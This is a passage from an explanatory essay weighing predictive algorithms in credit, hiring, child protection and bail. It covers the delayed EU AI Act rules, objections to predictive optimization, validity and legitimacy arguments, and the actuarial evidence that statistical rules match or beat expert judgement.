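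These rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the postponement, and the European Commission's timeline gives the same new date.

The Act sets no maximum share of wrongful rejections and no cost ratio. Like the EU's law on platforms, it requires a measurement but doesn't define a failing result. The measurement may also reveal little, because the bank's accuracy is about 90 per cent whether it approves everyone or turns away 50 good borrowers by refusing only the riskiest band.

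Technical standards may fill part of the gap. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them, and that a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Unless the standards specify tolerable errors for each use, providers and operators will still decide which errors are tolerable, subject to other laws such as those against discrimination.

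### The case against predicting people's futures

A better target would not satisfy Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They object to using machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then deciding about her on that basis. Their eight case studies include Upstart's lending model and a hiring tool from the company HireVue. Content filters are outside the argument, because they compare posts with existing rules and predict nobody's future. Wang and colleagues make seven objections:

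- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't keep her. Charging a risky borrower more can itself make default more likely.
- The data often record a stand-in for what matters. An employer might train a model on sales figures, which don't show how someone treats colleagues.
- The training data rarely match the place where the system is used. Some American courts use a pretrial risk tool in areas where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so it leads them to detain too many people.
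- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. A simple model with two pieces of information did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't remove every difference in error rates between groups with different base rates.
- People need a real chance to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
- People adapt to the score. A proposed American system would have allocated kidneys by how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys gave out at a younger age would have had a better chance, which discouraged them from looking after their kidneys.

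Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that nobody should use one until its developer has answered these objections. The need for answers is greatest when a public body uses the system, when the consequences are serious, when the system imposes burdens such as detention, and when people cannot go elsewhere. In the 2024 journal version, they restate their thesis that these objections cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms.

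The evidence for the objections is uneven. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of only one of the seven problems for Upstart, the limits to prediction, and of none for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They rated the remaining evidence for both systems as partial, which can mean that it comes from findings about a similar system or from their own analysis.

Operators can also address several of the problems by choosing a better outcome to predict, retraining on local data and employing staff to hear appeals. All of this costs money, which matters because developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient at the same time.

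Wang and colleagues show how a predictive system's problems can outweigh its benefits by imagining an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 per cent more licences. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, rejected teenagers can't find out what went wrong, and the safety gains erode. The example would be less persuasive if accidents stayed 15 per cent lower, because it would then be harder to say that the state should go back to a fixed age.

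### Whether the system predicts the right thing

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, start with the narrower question of whether a predictive system predicts what its designers think it predicts. They call such a system valid and consider validity a precondition for fairness. They recommend that developers imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, write down what they would ask it, and compare that with the data they have.

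In child protection, a developer might ask the oracle whether a child will come to harm if nobody investigates. The records contain two substitutes for the answer. One is whether somebody reports the family again, which the authorities know for every family, but people report poor families and families of colour more often whatever the risk to the child. The other is whether the authorities later remove the child from home, which they know only for families they investigated. Investigating can also change the result, because the family may get help. A model that ignores this could classify the families that an investigation would help as low-risk and recommend against investigating them.

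A lender can pass this test more easily than an employer. The lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay, and its records show whether similar borrowers did. But Coston and colleagues cite lending research in which the differences between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but may have only sales figures or interviewers' opinions. If no available record closely matches what the operator wants to know, a limit on errors achieves little because the operator will be counting the wrong errors.

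### Who is entitled to decide

Even a valid and accurate system could be used by people who have no right to make the decision. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish legitimacy, which concerns who may hold power over other people, from fairness, which concerns how they use it. A magistrate may set bail, but a passer-by may not, even if the passer-by is the better judge of risk. Stone and Mittelstadt count an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' *Against Predictive Optimization* among the works that confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. Wang and colleagues treat those qualities only as minimum conditions, because the public accepted the systems on the promise that they would have them.

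The distinction matters most for vendors. A bank already entitled to refuse loans may not need new authority to use a scoring model, unless the model changes the kind of power the bank has. But an outside company that designs the model also helps set the policy, often without authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, which gained influence over pretrial detention that previously belonged to the state.

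They doubt that consent can usually supply the missing authority, because people often can't understand these systems or avoid them. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. A public agency, for example, could have elected representatives approve the cost ratio instead of leaving it to a contractor.

### The actuarial reply

If the operator abandons its model, somebody still has to decide whom to release or lend to. Experts who replace the model will usually predict no better than it did and may predict worse, according to the studies reviewed in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025).

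The psychologist Paul Meehl collected early comparisons of experts and statistical rules in a book published in 1954. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons in 2000, and Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 in 2006:

| Review | Rule better | About the same | Expert better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grove, 2000 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir, 2006 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

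In Grove's review, "better" means more accurate by about five percentage points or more.

The rules can be very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men seeking parole in Illinois one point for each favourable factor they had, out of 21. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition, given how these studies keep score. Group people by their recorded data *x*. Of *N* people, *nₓ* have the data *x*, and a share *qₓ* of those will default. If a method makes the prediction *pₓ* for everyone in the group, and *L* is the penalty for that prediction when the person defaults (1) or repays (0), the average penalty is

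$$\sum_x\frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,L(p_x,1)+(1-q_x)\,L(p_x,0)\Big].$$

The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on the penalty and the group's default rate, *qₓ*. If the penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, the best prediction is *qₓ*. Past default rates are a sensible estimate of *qₓ* as long as the future resembles the past.

For 200 loan applicants with a 15 per cent risk of default, predicting that everyone will repay is right 170 times. An expert would find it hard to make more correct predictions than that. A loan officer who predicts that 20 of the applicants will default does better only if more than ten of those 20 do, and a random 20 would include about three defaulters.

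The officer might know something that is not in the data. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that experts can notice such exceptions, but he wanted someone to check how often they are right when they think they have found one.

### How far the evidence reaches

The reviews support using statistical rules where only a few outcomes are possible and the relevant facts are machine-readable. Recht adds that the rules go out of date. Some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. Relying on rules can also erode the expertise of the people who use them.

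These results may not hold for a language model that reads résumés. Burgess's rule and Upstart's model both draw on records of what happened to earlier people. When an employer asks a chatbot for a shortlist, the chatbot usually hasn't been trained on how that employer's past hires performed, so its judgement may be more like an expert's impression than an actuarial table.

Accurate predictions improve results for the people concerned only if they lead to useful action. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives two contrasting examples from education. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-guided advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, an observational study of a system that warns schools about students likely to drop out found little or no effect.

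The reviews also compare averages. A rule can make fewer mistakes than a judge overall but more about one group, and Recht points out that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. A public body may have good reasons to keep a less accurate predictor. For instance, people can question a caseworker about her reasoning. But when Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, it also kept the errors they make.

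Wang and colleagues suggest replacements other than expert judgement, such as simple published rules and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, so they do not have to defend expert judgement. The reviews compare statistical rules with experts, not with lotteries. A lottery does not predict who will do best, so it will usually select weaker candidates than an accurate model would, but the difference is small where prediction is poor.

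That makes the actuarial reply stronger for lending than for hiring. Loans have a clear outcome, and lenders have many comparable cases, although they lack repayment records for the applicants they refused. An employer with no good measure of job performance can't know whether its model predicts better than its recruiters. It could check applicants against the job's few real requirements and then draw lots for interviews among those who meet them.
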